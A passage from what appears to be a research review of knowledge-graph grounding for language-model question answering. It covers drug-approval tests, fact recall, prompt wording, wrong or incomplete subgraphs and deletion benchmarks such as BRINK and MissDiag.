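The gains also don't depend on a graph. In a further test, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put 40 invented facts into written documents and asked 80 questions about them. Without the documents, accuracy was 20 percent. Placing the relevant passage in the prompt raised it to 100 percent, and so did having a model extract each fact into a graph first. The graph method needed 40 calls to the model instead of 80, because the model had to extract each fact only once. It also kept a record of where each fact came from.

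### Drugs approved in 2026

The results were less clear with real drugs. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. They asked the models which drug treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. The models should have had to guess, but they answered about 84 percent of the questions correctly from memory.

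Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute this to the drugs' names. Generic drug names follow an international system in which parts of the word indicate the type of drug. The ending "-penem" indicates an antibiotic, which suits a urinary tract infection, and "-trelvir" indicates an antiviral of the kind used against COVID. The models failed most clearly on pivekimab sunirine, whose name doesn't indicate that it treats a rare blood cancer, choosing it correctly once in 12 attempts. Both the agent and the program with no language model got it right from the graph.

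The names probably explain a lot of this, especially in multiple choice, where a telling name also helps to rule out a wrong option. But Mandarapu and Kunkunuru didn't test the explanation, for example by replacing the names with meaningless ones, and some results fit it poorly. The models matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome about 83 percent of the time, though Mandarapu and Kunkunuru count that name among the opaque ones. New drugs usually go through years of clinical trials, and researchers publish papers about them along the way, so a model could have read about a drug's intended use well before 2026. The approval date therefore doesn't establish that a fact was outside the training data.

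The result led Mandarapu and Kunkunuru to amend their rule. Under the amended rule, grounding helps when the fact is neither in the training data nor something the model can work out from what it knows. This is an improvement, but it still assumes that a model can use whatever was in its training data.

### In the training data, recalled or inferable

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested that assumption with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. They distinguish facts a model has stored from facts it can produce when asked.

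To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. To test recall, they asked four questions without the context. Two asked for the second entity in the fact and two asked for the first, each in two wordings. Each model answered every question eight times. If *g*(*q*) is the share of correct answers to question *q*, then

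- the model has encoded the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with context
- the model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions without context.

The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when they had to answer immediately. The definition of knowing is strict, so these failures include facts that a model could state in one direction but not the other. Obscure facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-read. But it could directly recall only 63 percent of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 85 percent from the most-read.

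Letting the models reason before answering cut recall failures to 11 or 12 percent. Reasoning also let them correctly answer questions about 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had apparently never encoded. Some of those answers may be inferences like the ones from drug names.

A model can therefore fail to encode a fact that was in its training data, or encode it but be unable to recall it. It can also infer a fact that it never encountered. The net-gain condition depends only on the model's answer, not on how the model reached it. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise an answer among several options when they couldn't produce it unaided. All of Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's graph tests were multiple choice, so they may understate how much a graph would help someone who asks a question without giving options.

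### Public drug facts that models do not know

Rayeed and colleagues most directly tested the claim that PrimeKG's facts are redundant by asking models about those facts. They turned 600 indications and 600 contraindications into five-option questions and gave them to five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5 percent for the smallest model to 49.8 percent for the largest. Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22 and 27 percent at every size, barely better than guessing.

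The main reason may be that few texts mention these facts. In a larger sample, Wikipedia's drug articles mentioned 20 percent of the indications that PrimeKG lists and 10 percent of the contraindications. Both figures are probably too low, because PrimeKG often lists a narrow subtype of a disease where an article names the general condition. Still, a fact can be in a public database and rarely appear in prose. A model may also fail to recall a fact that does appear in prose. When Wikipedia mentioned the fact, the largest model was right on 84 percent of indications but only 40 percent of contraindications, though the second figure is based on just 40 facts.

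Rayeed and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a harder set of questions, with and without a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts. When the passage named the right condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. When it mentioned neither the condition nor its broader disease family, accuracy fell by 8.9 and 11.3 points respectively, because the models more often chose the option "Not enough information to tell". That may be sensible, but it meant the models lost some answers they had got right without the passage.

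These models are much weaker than gpt-5.2 and were given passages instead of triples, so the results don't show that gpt-5.2 would gain from PrimeKG, but they do show that a public medical fact can be new to a model. The same is true of general knowledge. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) measured an average F1 of 0.30 for six models without a graph and 0.63 with public facts from Wikidata, although the two prompts differed in other ways. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on PopQA's obscure subjects from 27 to 81 percent by training it to query a public graph.

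So "only for out-of-training knowledge" is too strong, but grounding does produce large gains when a question depends on a fact that the model can neither recall nor infer, the graph contains that fact, and the retriever finds it. The invented facts met all three conditions. Most of the MedQA questions that the models got wrong must have failed at least one, but the published figures don't show which. Whether a graph is public is only a rough guide to whether a model needs it. A hospital could find out more reliably by testing its model on a sample of the graph's facts, worded the way its doctors would ask.

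## What the prompt contains and what it tells the model to do

Even when a retriever finds the right fact, the prompt also contains other triples and an instruction about how to use them. Canedo varied both the triples and the instruction in 16 experiments, with 30,841 trials on six models from three vendors: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

These experiments don't use a retriever. Each of the 125 questions comes with a query, known to be correct, that fetches its answer from Wikidata. Canedo used the query to find the answer path, then added true facts about nearby entities to bring the prompt up to 50 triples. Eighty-two of the questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0 and need one or two hops. The other 43 come from QALD-10, a harder set, and need three or more.

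Most of the experiments use one of two prompts. The strict prompt tells the model to answer only from the supplied facts and to reply with a line beginning with "Answer:" followed by a list of the triples it used. The permissive prompt presents the triples as background information and tells the model to use them along with its own knowledge. It doesn't specify a reply format, which later caused trouble with the scoring.

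### The answer path and the triples around it

In one experiment, Canedo kept the answer path in the prompt and replaced the other triples, in steps, with triples from an unrelated question. The path made up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so by the last step about half of the prompt was unrelated to the question. F1 changed by +0.003 (95 percent interval −0.019 to +0.031). The models might have avoided some damage by answering from memory, but F1 also didn't fall on the 48 questions that they couldn't answer at all without a graph (+0.015).

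Canedo concludes that a retriever should concentrate on finding the answer path, and that removing other triples brings no measurable benefit. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the triples Canedo replaced were never on the answer path. They counted as relevant because they came from the question's own neighbourhood, so the model didn't need about half of the "fully relevant" prompt. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of unneeded triples, and the unrelated kind may be easier to ignore. In *SKA-Bench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found such a difference on questions from WebQSP and CWQ. With the same amount of text in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored an F1 of 58 when the extra triples were less than two hops away and 68 when they were at least four hops away. GPT-4o scored 72 and 75.

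Canedo tested the amount of clutter separately. On the 77 questions that appeared at every size, F1 was 0.752 with only the answer path, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Across all the questions run at each size, the path alone seemed to do worse (0.591) than 25 triples (0.737), but the program had skipped some questions at some sizes, and the ones left at 25 triples were easier. Going from 50 triples to 200, by adding facts from other questions, raised F1 by 0.007.

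The losses in *SKA-Bench* were much larger. Human annotators marked the triples each question needed, about four on average, and the researchers added more and more of the surrounding subgraph. As the total rose from 34 triples to 1,167, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 85 to 59, and the F1 of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 90 to 65.

The two sets of results are compatible because the proportions of needed triples in their prompts barely overlap. The answer path filled nearly half of Canedo's 50-triple prompts and roughly a tenth of the 200-triple ones. In *SKA-Bench*, the needed triples made up an eighth of the shortest prompts and less than half a percent of the longest. This difference may also explain why the order of the triples affected results in *SKA-Bench* but not in Canedo's tests. With 150 triples in the *SKA-Bench* prompt, GPT-4o scored 82 when the needed ones came first, 84 when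 they came last and 73 when they were scattered.

How well a model handles extra facts also depends on its strength. Jwa and colleagues gave seven open models either about 15 selected facts per WebQSP question or the 100 facts that SubgraphRAG ranked highest. The models got the complete answer exactly right 54 percent of the time with the short list and 44 percent with the long one, even though the long list more often contained every correct answer. GPT-5 with reasoning did equally well with both. On the family stories of CLUTRR, the open models lost between 19 and 56 percent of their accuracy when two irrelevant facts about people on the answer path were added. The prompt let them reply that the facts were insufficient.

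So clutter around the answer path seems to do little harm when the model is strong and the path makes up a good part of the prompt. Guo and colleagues saw the decline with more retrieved paths in a 7-billion-parameter model, so clutter could still be part of the reason. An average change near zero can also mean that answers flipped in both directions and cancelled out, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports for irrelevant context in general. Canedo doesn't report how many answers flipped.

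Canedo tested seven formats that a program can use to write out the triples. Five scored between 0.58 and 0.59. The other two, which show relations only as Wikidata codes (such as P166 instead of "award received"), scored about 0.50. The gap was largest on one-hop questions and had mostly closed by three hops. The missing names are the most likely cause, but no experiment tested this by adding names to the two weaker formats.

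### A wrong subgraph compared with no subgraph

Canedo also removed the answer path by giving each question the whole subgraph of a different question. The table shows F1 across all six models.

| Supplied facts | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 | not run |
| None | 0.035 | not run | 0.299 |
| Wrong subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 | not run |

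Under the permissive prompt, swapping the correct subgraph for a wrong one lowers F1 by 0.396. Only part of that drop is harm, because the swap also removes useful facts that a model with no graph lacks too. The harm is the loss compared with having no graph, which is 0.068 (F1 is 0.299 with no graph and 0.231 with a wrong one). If F1 is read loosely as a share of right answers, a wrong subgraph makes the models lose about 23 percent of the answers they get right alone (the *h* of the net-gain condition).

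Even this comparison changes the prompt's wording as well as the facts. The paper's introduction and several other passages attribute the 0.299 to the permissive prompt, but Canedo later explains that it came from a third prompt, which only told the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without facts, so the 0.068 includes any effect of the change in wording. The harm could be larger than 0.068, which Canedo treats as its limit, because the permissive prompt without facts might have scored above 0.299.

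The results for individual models suggest that the prompt's wording could matter about as much as the wrong facts. Two of the six models did better with a wrong graph than with none. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 to 0.387, and GPT-5 Mini rose from 0.282 to 0.356. Facts about an unrelated subject can hardly have supplied the answers, so the gains must come from the different prompt, from chance, or from Canedo's rerunning many of these two models' blank replies with a higher token limit. The other four models must have lost about 0.13 each on average to bring the overall average change to −0.068, which therefore describes neither group well. Haiku scored just 0.027 with the wrong graph.

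When the models were given a wrong subgraph, their correct answers came from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on those they couldn't. With a private graph, nearly every question would be one the models couldn't already answer.

An unrelated subgraph is also a fairly easy test, since a model can detect that facts about Jenson Button don't answer a question about a poet. Canedo warns that models don't detect wrong subgraphs, but also attributes the score of 0.005 under the strict prompt to models declining to answer, which suggests they did detect that something was missing. False facts about the right subject do more damage. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) replaced the answer path with plausible wrong triples. Two open models that were free to use their memory then correctly answered only 8 and 12 percent of the questions they could answer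 without retrieved facts.

### Telling the model to use only the facts

The largest effect in the study came from the instruction. When Canedo replaced the facts with a line stating that none were available, the models' F1 was 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 under the plain one. A reworded strict prompt gave 0.019. The models were following the strict prompt when they refused to answer, and F1 scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

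Canedo regards this as a problem for experiments, not for working systems, where the retriever supplies facts. But retrievers sometimes return nothing. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's agent got an empty result for 18 percent of its exam questions. A system that kept the strict prompt in such cases would lose any answers the model could have given from memory.

Letting a model use its own knowledge doesn't always restore the accuracy it loses when given retrieved documents, at least in small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 questions. The model answered 19.5 percent correctly with no documents and 12 percent when told to answer from retrieved ones. When told to use the documents only if they helped and otherwise rely on its own knowledge, it answered 12.5 percent correctly.

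### How mismatched prompts produced a false finding

Canedo originally reported that graphs help on short questions and hurt on long ones, and then retracted the claim. The next table shows how the mistake came about. (The plain-instruction scores for one to three hops follow from the gains given in the paper.)

| Hops | Questions | No graph, strict | No graph, plain instruction | Graph, strict | Graph, permissive |
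|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.014 | 0.172 | 0.823 | 0.871 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.046 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.044 | 0.394 | 0.311 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.061 | 0.545 | 0.208 | 0.425 |

When models with and without the graph both get the strict prompt, which forbids them from using their memory, the graph raises the score by 0.81 at one hop, 0.52 at two and 0.27 at three. At four hops it adds 0.15, which could be chance with only 12 questions. The original comparison gave the strict prompt only to the models with the graph. The models without it got the plain instruction and could use their memory, so the graph appears to lower the score by 0.08 at three hops and 0.34 at four.

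This mistake is easy to make because an experimenter who removes the facts from a prompt will naturally also remove the instruction to use only those facts, since it no longer makes sense. Canedo suspects that other published evaluations contain the same mistake but hasn't checked.

Matching the prompts shows how much the graph itself contributes, but only for a model that isn't allowed to use its memory, and such a model will gain from almost any graph that contains some answers. Someone deciding whether to add a graph needs to compare how well the model does with the graph and how well it does when free to answer by itself, which is *p* in the net-gain condition. The original numbers still show that someone who replaced an ordinary chatbot with a strictly grounded one would have got worse answers to these longer questions. That loss came largely from the instruction, so it was a mistake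 to blame the graph for it.

The same mismatch affects another pair of figures in the paper. On QALD-10, the harder question set, the models scored 0.427 without a graph and 0.270 with one. The paper doesn't name the prompts where it gives these scores, but the scores by hop count identify them. Averaged over the 41 questions with three or four hops, the plain instruction without a graph gives 0.44 and the strict prompt with one gives 0.28. Both are close to the published figures, which also include two longer questions, so the apparent loss of 0.157 repeats the retracted comparison. Under the permissive prompt, the same 41 questions average 0.45 with the graph, almost the same as the 0.44 without it.

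Even under the permissive prompt, adding facts from the graph lowered scores by 0.12 on four-hop questions. This doesn't show that models struggle to reason over long paths, because every question with one or two hops comes from LC-QuAD 2.0 and every longer one comes from QALD-10. The sets differ in several other ways. QALD-10 questions have 7.7 correct answers on average, compared with 3.1 for LC-QuAD 2.0. When the models answer from memory, their scores rise with the number of hops, from 0.17 to 0.55, perhaps because the questions with more hops are about better-known subjects. If those questions were simply harder, we would expect the scores to fall.

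The subgraphs for QALD-10 were also poor. The complete answer was present in 76 of the 82 subgraphs for LC-QuAD 2.0 but in only 16 of the 43 for QALD-10. A few of the QALD-10 questions ask for a count, which no triple contains. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the program matched the name to the wrong Alexander, and the prompt contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. Only four of the 12 four-hop questions had a subgraph with the full answer, so the loss at that depth is probably another case of a wrong or incomplete subgraph interfering with the model's memory. As a proportion, the loss is 22 percent, close to the 23 percent from the experiment with wrong subgraphs, though 12 questions are too few to draw much from the similarity.

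### The cost of the strict prompt when the facts are right

System builders would benefit most from knowing how much worse the strict prompt does when retrieval has worked. Canedo ran this experiment, but the result was inconclusive. Replies to the strict prompt have a line beginning with "Answer:", which the scoring program looks for. Replies to the permissive prompt are often ordinary prose, so the program falls back on a second method of finding the answer. This method recovered answers from 76 replies, all of them to the permissive prompt.

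The strict prompt scores 0.045 lower than the permissive one when the rescued replies are included and 0.039 higher when they are left out. Both differences are statistically significant and come from the same replies, so collecting more data wouldn't settle which prompt does better. Reading prose answers seems fairer than failing them for their form, but Canedo hadn't checked that the program reads either form correctly. The strict prompt also differs from the permissive one in both banning the use of memory and requiring a list of evidence. A proper test would ask for the same form of reply under both prompts and vary only the ban.

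In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) avoided the scoring problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the reply is a single letter. They told six open models to use only passages that apply to the question and otherwise to choose "insufficient information". The models were misled less often by true passages about the wrong year, place or entity, mainly because they declined to answer far more often. But accuracy also fell when the prompt contained a passage with the correct answer. This suggests that a strict instruction can lower accuracy even when the model is given the right fact, though the loss may not be the same size with graphs, because the evidence was text and the models were smaller than most of Canedo's.

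Changing the wording of a prompt can matter as much as choosing better facts. In the WebQSP experiment by Jwa and colleagues, their short list of facts raised exact matches by an average of 10 points over SubgraphRAG's list. When they kept the short list but used the prompt written for SubgraphRAG, every open model lost between 3.5 and 15.7 points.

### Why the results differ from the clinical ones

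Canedo found that public facts from Wikidata helped a great deal, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found no benefit from a public medical graph. Canedo attributes the difference to the baseline: without a graph, the clinical models could use their memory and Canedo's could not, so Wikidata had much more to add.

The ban on memory explains only part of the gain from the correct subgraph. Under the strict prompt, the subgraph raises F1 from 0.035 to 0.579, a gain of 0.544. When the models may use their memory both with and without the subgraph, F1 rises from 0.299 to 0.627, a gain of 0.328. The ban therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the original gain. In the second comparison, the two prompts still differ in wording, and the 0.627 depends on the scoring program's second method. But if every reply rescued by that method counted as wrong, the score with the subgraph would still be about 0.54,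 well above 0.299.

Almost all of the remaining gain comes from LC-QuAD 2.0, where adding the graph raised F1 from 0.23 to 0.73 when the models were allowed to use their memory in both cases. The models evidently couldn't produce most of the LC-QuAD 2.0 answers from memory, even though Canedo thinks the entities were almost certainly in their training data. The prompt nearly always contained the information they lacked. In the clinical test, the models already got most answers right from memory, and it isn't known how often the graph contained the information they lacked. QALD-10 is closer to the clinical test. The models did better from memory than on LC-QuAD 2.0, the subgraphs often lacked the complete answer, and adding the graph hardly changed F1.

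## Graphs with missing facts

A graph can correct a model only if it contains the relevant fact, and real graphs have gaps. Zhou and colleagues measured how such gaps affect RoG, Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever by deleting triples from the graph behind WebQSP and CWQ. In some runs they deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of all triples at random. In another run, they randomly picked one of the shortest paths from each question's topic entity to its answers and deleted one triple from that path.

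The table shows accuracy on WebQSP in percent. Accuracy here is what most other papers call recall.

| Graph | RoG | Think-on-Graph | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.75 | 44.19 | 53.43 |
| 20% of triples deleted at random | 72.15 | 41.61 | 50.88 |
| One triple cut from a shortest path | 65.43 | 38.25 | 49.36 |
| No retrieval | 50.46 | 34.63 | 29.72 |

The paper gives the drops in brackets as relative changes, so RoG's "14.70%" after the cut is a fall of 11.3 points. (Two of the bracketed figures for Think-on-Graph don't match its scores on either reading.)

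RoG's model scores 26.3 points higher with the full graph than without retrieval. Randomly deleting a fifth of the triples removes 17 percent of that gain, and the single cut removes 43 percent. If a question lost its whole gain whenever any triple on its path was deleted, random deletion would have removed about a quarter of the gain, because a fifth of the one-hop questions and 36 percent of the two-hop questions would have a broken path. The actual loss is a bit smaller, so other routes through the graph probably help sometimes.

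Removing these facts breaks a path for every question, yet RoG still scores 15 points higher than it does without retrieval. Many questions have several correct answers, and the removal often affects only one of them, so this lead doesn't show that RoG can compensate for the missing facts.

The paper's examples suggest that the systems rarely found another path to the answer. One question is which country Justin Bieber was born in, and its annotated answer path is a single triple giving his nationality as Canadian. Without that triple, the graph still lists his place of birth as London (in Ontario) and places London in Canada. All the systems failed. RoG answered London and G-Retriever answered Ontario, so both had reached the right part of the graph but not the country. The surviving path is better evidence than the deleted triple, since people can be citizens of a country they weren't born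 in. Part of the problem may be that RoG plans its chains before it searches the graph, so the plan can't account for missing triples.

On both question sets, all three systems still did better with a damaged graph than with no graph. Zhou and colleagues conclude that incomplete graphs remain worth using.

### Damaged graphs and stronger models

That conclusion depends on how much the model already knows. The models in the deletion study scored between 30 and 50 percent on WebQSP without retrieval. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) ran Think-on-Graph with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which know far more. The researchers removed 40 percent of the triples on the questions' answer paths, along with any other direct links between the same entities. The scores are hit rates in percent.

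| Graph | WebQSP, GPT-5.5 | WebQSP, Opus 4.8 | CWQ, GPT-5.5 | CWQ, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.7 | 74.0 | 62.8 |
| Full | 86.2 | 85.8 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| 40% of needed triples removed | 78.6 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 68.2 |

The full graph helped in all four cases. The damaged graph helped only Opus 4.8 on CWQ, where the model was weakest alone. In the other three cases, the damaged graph left the score about the same as with no graph or slightly lower.

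The incomplete graph probably made some answers worse, even though the average scores don't show it. Many questions kept their full answer path, and the graph presumably still helped with those. If the overall score is still no better than with no graph, Think-on-Graph must have done worse than the model alone on the questions with broken paths. This is surprising for a system that answers from memory when its search fails. The model may have judged the remaining facts sufficient and answered from them, so it never reached the fallback. In the net-gain condition, missing triples lower *r* because the graph can correct fewer errors, and misleading leftover facts can raise *h*.

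Better use of the remaining graph can recover part of the loss. El Khatib and Difallah's own system predicts missing links from patterns in the remaining triples. On the damaged graph, it scored 83.8 percent on WebQSP with GPT-5.5 and 85.4 percent with Opus 4.8.

### Deleting only what the graph still implies

A lower score after deletion can mean that the system reasoned badly or that the question had become unanswerable. Suppose an experimenter deletes the triple linking Israel to the parliamentary system. If the remaining triples don't imply that fact, even a perfect reasoner might not be able to recover it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of their deletions may have removed facts that the rest of the graph did not imply.

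The same group then built a test that avoids the problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, introduced BRINK, a set of questions about deleted facts that a rule can still derive from the rest of the graph. A program called AMIE3 finds the rules by searching the graph for regularities. One such rule says that a child of your parent is your sibling:

hasParent(*X*, *Z*) ∧ hasChild(*Z*, *Y*) ⇒ hasSibling(*X*, *Y*)

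The part before the arrow is the rule's body and the part after it is the head. AMIE3 judges a rule by how often the graph bears it out:

- Support is the number of pairs (*X*, *Y*) for which the graph contains both the body and the head.
- Confidence is the support divided by the number of pairs for which the graph contains the body.
- Head coverage is the support divided by the number of triples in the graph that have the head's relation.

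Suppose the graph lists Justin, Jaxon and Jazmyn Bieber as children of Jeremy Bieber. Excluding pairs of a child with itself, the body holds for six ordered pairs, such as (Justin, Jaxon) and (Jaxon, Justin). Suppose the graph also contains the sibling triples that start from Justin or Jaxon, but none that start from Jazmyn. Support is 4 and confidence is 4/6, or 67 percent. If the graph has eight sibling triples in all, head coverage is 50 percent.

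The two missing triples are true, yet they count against the rule. So AMIE3 also computes a more lenient confidence, which includes a pair only if the graph lists at least one sibling for its first member. This drops Jazmyn's two pairs and raises the rule's confidence to 4/4, or 100 percent. The lenient version assumes that if a graph lists any of a person's siblings, it lists them all.

For each rule, Zhou and colleagues took up to 30 cases where the graph contained both body and head. They deleted the head but kept every triple that another selected case needed. In the example, they might delete the triple that makes Jaxon Justin's sibling but keep the ones linking both to Jeremy. GPT-4 then wrote a question about the deleted fact. The answer key lists every correct answer from the original graph, so Jazmyn would also count. Jaxon is the "hard answer", which a system has to infer.

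They did this for three graphs. Family contains only family relationships, FB15k-237 is a part of Freebase, and Wikidata5m has about 20 million triples. They deleted 10 percent of Family, 3 percent of FB15k-237 and 0.2 percent of Wikidata5m.

A fact described as "still derivable" may be a plausible guess rather than a certain conclusion. The paper calls its rules "high-confidence", but the minimum confidence is only 0.3 (0.4 on the lenient measure). In one published example, the conclusion is that person 205 is the brother of person 139, because 139 is the father of person 14 and 205 is 14's uncle. But 205 could instead be the brother of 14's mother. In another, the conclusion is that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars, which is plausible but not proven by the facts used: the film's country is the United States, which contains New York, whose economic output the graph gives in dollars.

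The answer key is still right, since the deleted facts were in the original graph. But a model that abstains gets no credit, even if the remaining facts don't determine the answer.

To check whether the questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave models both the relevant path and the rule. GPT-3.5 recovered 84 to 88 percent of the deleted answers and GPT-4o 90 to 94 percent. This shows that the models can apply a rule they are given, but not that they would, or should, accept the same conclusion from the facts alone.

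### How well the systems recovered deleted facts

El Khatib and Difallah reproduce BRINK's F1 scores for Wikidata5m, with entities shown by name. Two of the systems have not yet been described in this report. Plan-on-Graph splits a question into parts and revises its search as it goes, and StructGPT gives the language model functions for looking things up.

| System | Trained on the task | Full graph | Incomplete graph |
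|---|---|---|---|
| StructGPT | No | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Plan-on-Graph | No | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Think-on-Graph | No | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| RoG and GNN-RAG | Yes | 0.78 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.68 |
| G-Retriever | Yes | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The three untrained systems lost about half their score. They used GPT-3.5, which was given the names but evidently couldn't supply the missing facts from memory. RoG and GNN-RAG lost 14 to 21 percent. G-Retriever's score barely changed, but it was already low. G-Retriever picks facts by their wording instead of following paths, so it often finds the topic and the answer whether or not a triple links them, along with a lot of irrelevant material.

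Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs teaches a system to use indirect paths. That is plausible, but the training and test questions come from the same mined rules. RoG could have learned from the training set that a film's country indicates the currency of its budget, and then applied that pattern to another film. The scores therefore don't show how well RoG would infer a missing fact that requires a rule it hadn't seen in training.

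The results by type of rule give some reason for doubt. RoG was generally better than Plan-on-Graph at recovering deleted answers, but worse when the rule was symmetric, as with "if *A* is *B*'s spouse, *B* is *A*'s spouse". This should be the easiest inference of all. Training also isn't the only way to improve. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GR-Agent*, tested an untrained agent that lists the chains of relations leading out of the topic entity before choosing among them. On FB15k-237, the deleted answer appeared in 64 percent of its successful replies to questions based on symmetric rules, compared with 50 percent for Plan-on-Graph. (A reply is successful if it contains any correct answer.)

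Ordinary hit rates can hide such failures because a question may have other correct answers that are still in the graph. One example is Generate-on-Graph, which prompts the language model for missing triples (covered under "Filling missing facts from the model's memory"). On Family, it gave at least one correct answer for 60 percent of questions with the full graph and 58 percent with the incomplete one. But the share of questions where it gave the deleted answer fell from about 58 to 16 percent.

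Most errors occur during retrieval, before the language model starts reasoning. In BRINK, the system had retrieved no path supporting the answer in about 70 percent of failures. When El Khatib and Difallah tested their own system on WebQSP and CWQ, the correct answer was missing from the retrieved chains in 84 to 86 percent of errors with the full graph, and in 93 percent or more after they removed 80 percent of the needed triples.

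### Numbers in place of names

BRINK's main tests replace each entity's name with a random number, so a question might read "Who is 139's brother?" and a model can't answer from memory. To measure the effect of names, Zhou and colleagues ran the systems on FB15k-237 with three kinds of label: random numbers, Freebase codes (Barack Obama is /m/02mjmr) and ordinary names.

Entity names raised F1 substantially with both the full and the incomplete graph. Freebase codes were hardly better than random numbers. If the models had learned in training which code belongs to which entity, they made no use of that knowledge here.

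Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems rely heavily on what the language model has memorized. Memory probably explains part of the result, since a name lets the model recall facts missing from the graph. But names also improved scores with the full graph, which contains the triple that answers the question, so memory should be unnecessary. Memory could still have helped when the retriever missed that triple, but removing names also causes other problems.

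Names show what kind of thing an entity is. Asked who Ian Holm's spouse is, one system retrieved the triple naming Penelope Wilton, along with many irrelevant ones, and answered "Marriage", which came from triples about the type of union between other people. The paper attributes this to a failure to infer that marriage works in both directions, but the retrieved triple answers the question without that inference. If the model was given numbers instead of names, as in the main tests, it couldn't distinguish "Marriage" from a person. Names would make this mistake much less likely.

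The same may apply to a question about which country the French department of Calvados is in. The retriever stopped at Lower Normandy and the city of Caen, and the model answered "Spain". A model given those names would almost certainly have answered "France", but this one was given numbers instead, and could not work out the country from them.

Replacing entity names with numbers can also make retrieval worse. Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever both use entity names to choose what to retrieve, so without names they can use only the relations. Names can also be evidence about the answer, as when two siblings share a surname.

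A better test of memory would replace real names with invented ones of the same kind, so that the model would have nothing to recall but could still tell a person from a city. Unfamiliar names needn't be an obstacle in themselves, since models in the clinical experiments scored close to 100 percent with a graph of fictional drugs and diseases. The gap in scores between real and invented names would be a better measure of memory, and the gap between invented names and numbers would show how much of the drop has other causes.

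### Where the missing triple was

The damage also depends on which triple is missing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, started with questions that each come with a small graph of supporting facts. They removed about 30 percent of the triples in four different ways, while keeping the question and the answer key the same:

- at random
- near the topic, by removing triples that touch the topic entity but not an answer
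- by relation, starting with the most common relation in the small graph
- near the answer, by removing triples that touch an answer or are one hop away from it, closest first.

They ran 13 systems on the same 1,050 questions and the same damaged graphs, so differences in which facts were missing can't explain differences between systems. For six of the systems, the table shows F1 with all the facts, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the change after each kind of removal. ReaRev and NSM are graph neural networks trained on the task. The two Qwen models receive the triples in the prompt, and the smaller one also serves as the language model for StructGPT and Think-on-Graph.

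| System | All facts | Random | Near topic | By relation | Near answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −2.7 | −11.9 |
| NSM | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | +5.2 | −12.1 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | −9.6 | +0.7 | −8.0 | −13.8 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | −7.0 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −5.5 | −17.0 |

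Losing triples near the answer was the most harmful for all 13 systems, lowering their scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. This makes sense for a language model because the prompt lists only triples, so an entity that has lost all its triples disappears from the prompt. If that entity is the answer, the model can name it only from memory.

The results for different kinds of question support this. For the four models that received the triples directly, removing triples near the answer lowered scores by 27 points when the supporting graph was small and by 7 points when it was large. A larger graph is more likely to mention the answer elsewhere. The drop was also greater for questions with several answers (30 points) than for those with one (14 points), probably because each answer may depend on its own triple.

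Losing triples near the topic usually did little harm, since the answer tends to stay in the prompt. In the question about the type of government in the country with Northern District, removing the triple that links Northern District to Israel still leaves Israel linked to the parliamentary system. A model could answer correctly just by picking the only form of government mentioned, even though the remaining facts no longer connect that answer to the question. A small drop in F1 therefore doesn't prove that the missing fact was unnecessary as evidence.

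In other cases, the removed triples were probably never needed. The small graphs can include extra facts around the topic entity, and this kind of removal tends to target them. Removing them leaves fewer wrong paths to follow, which may be why NSM gained 24 points and NuTrea, another graph neural network, gained 10. Canedo likewise found that triples off the answer path contributed nothing measurable. The removals may also have differed in size. If a graph had too few triples near the topic to fill the 30 percent quota, the program removed only the ones it found, which could make losses near the topic look milder than they are.

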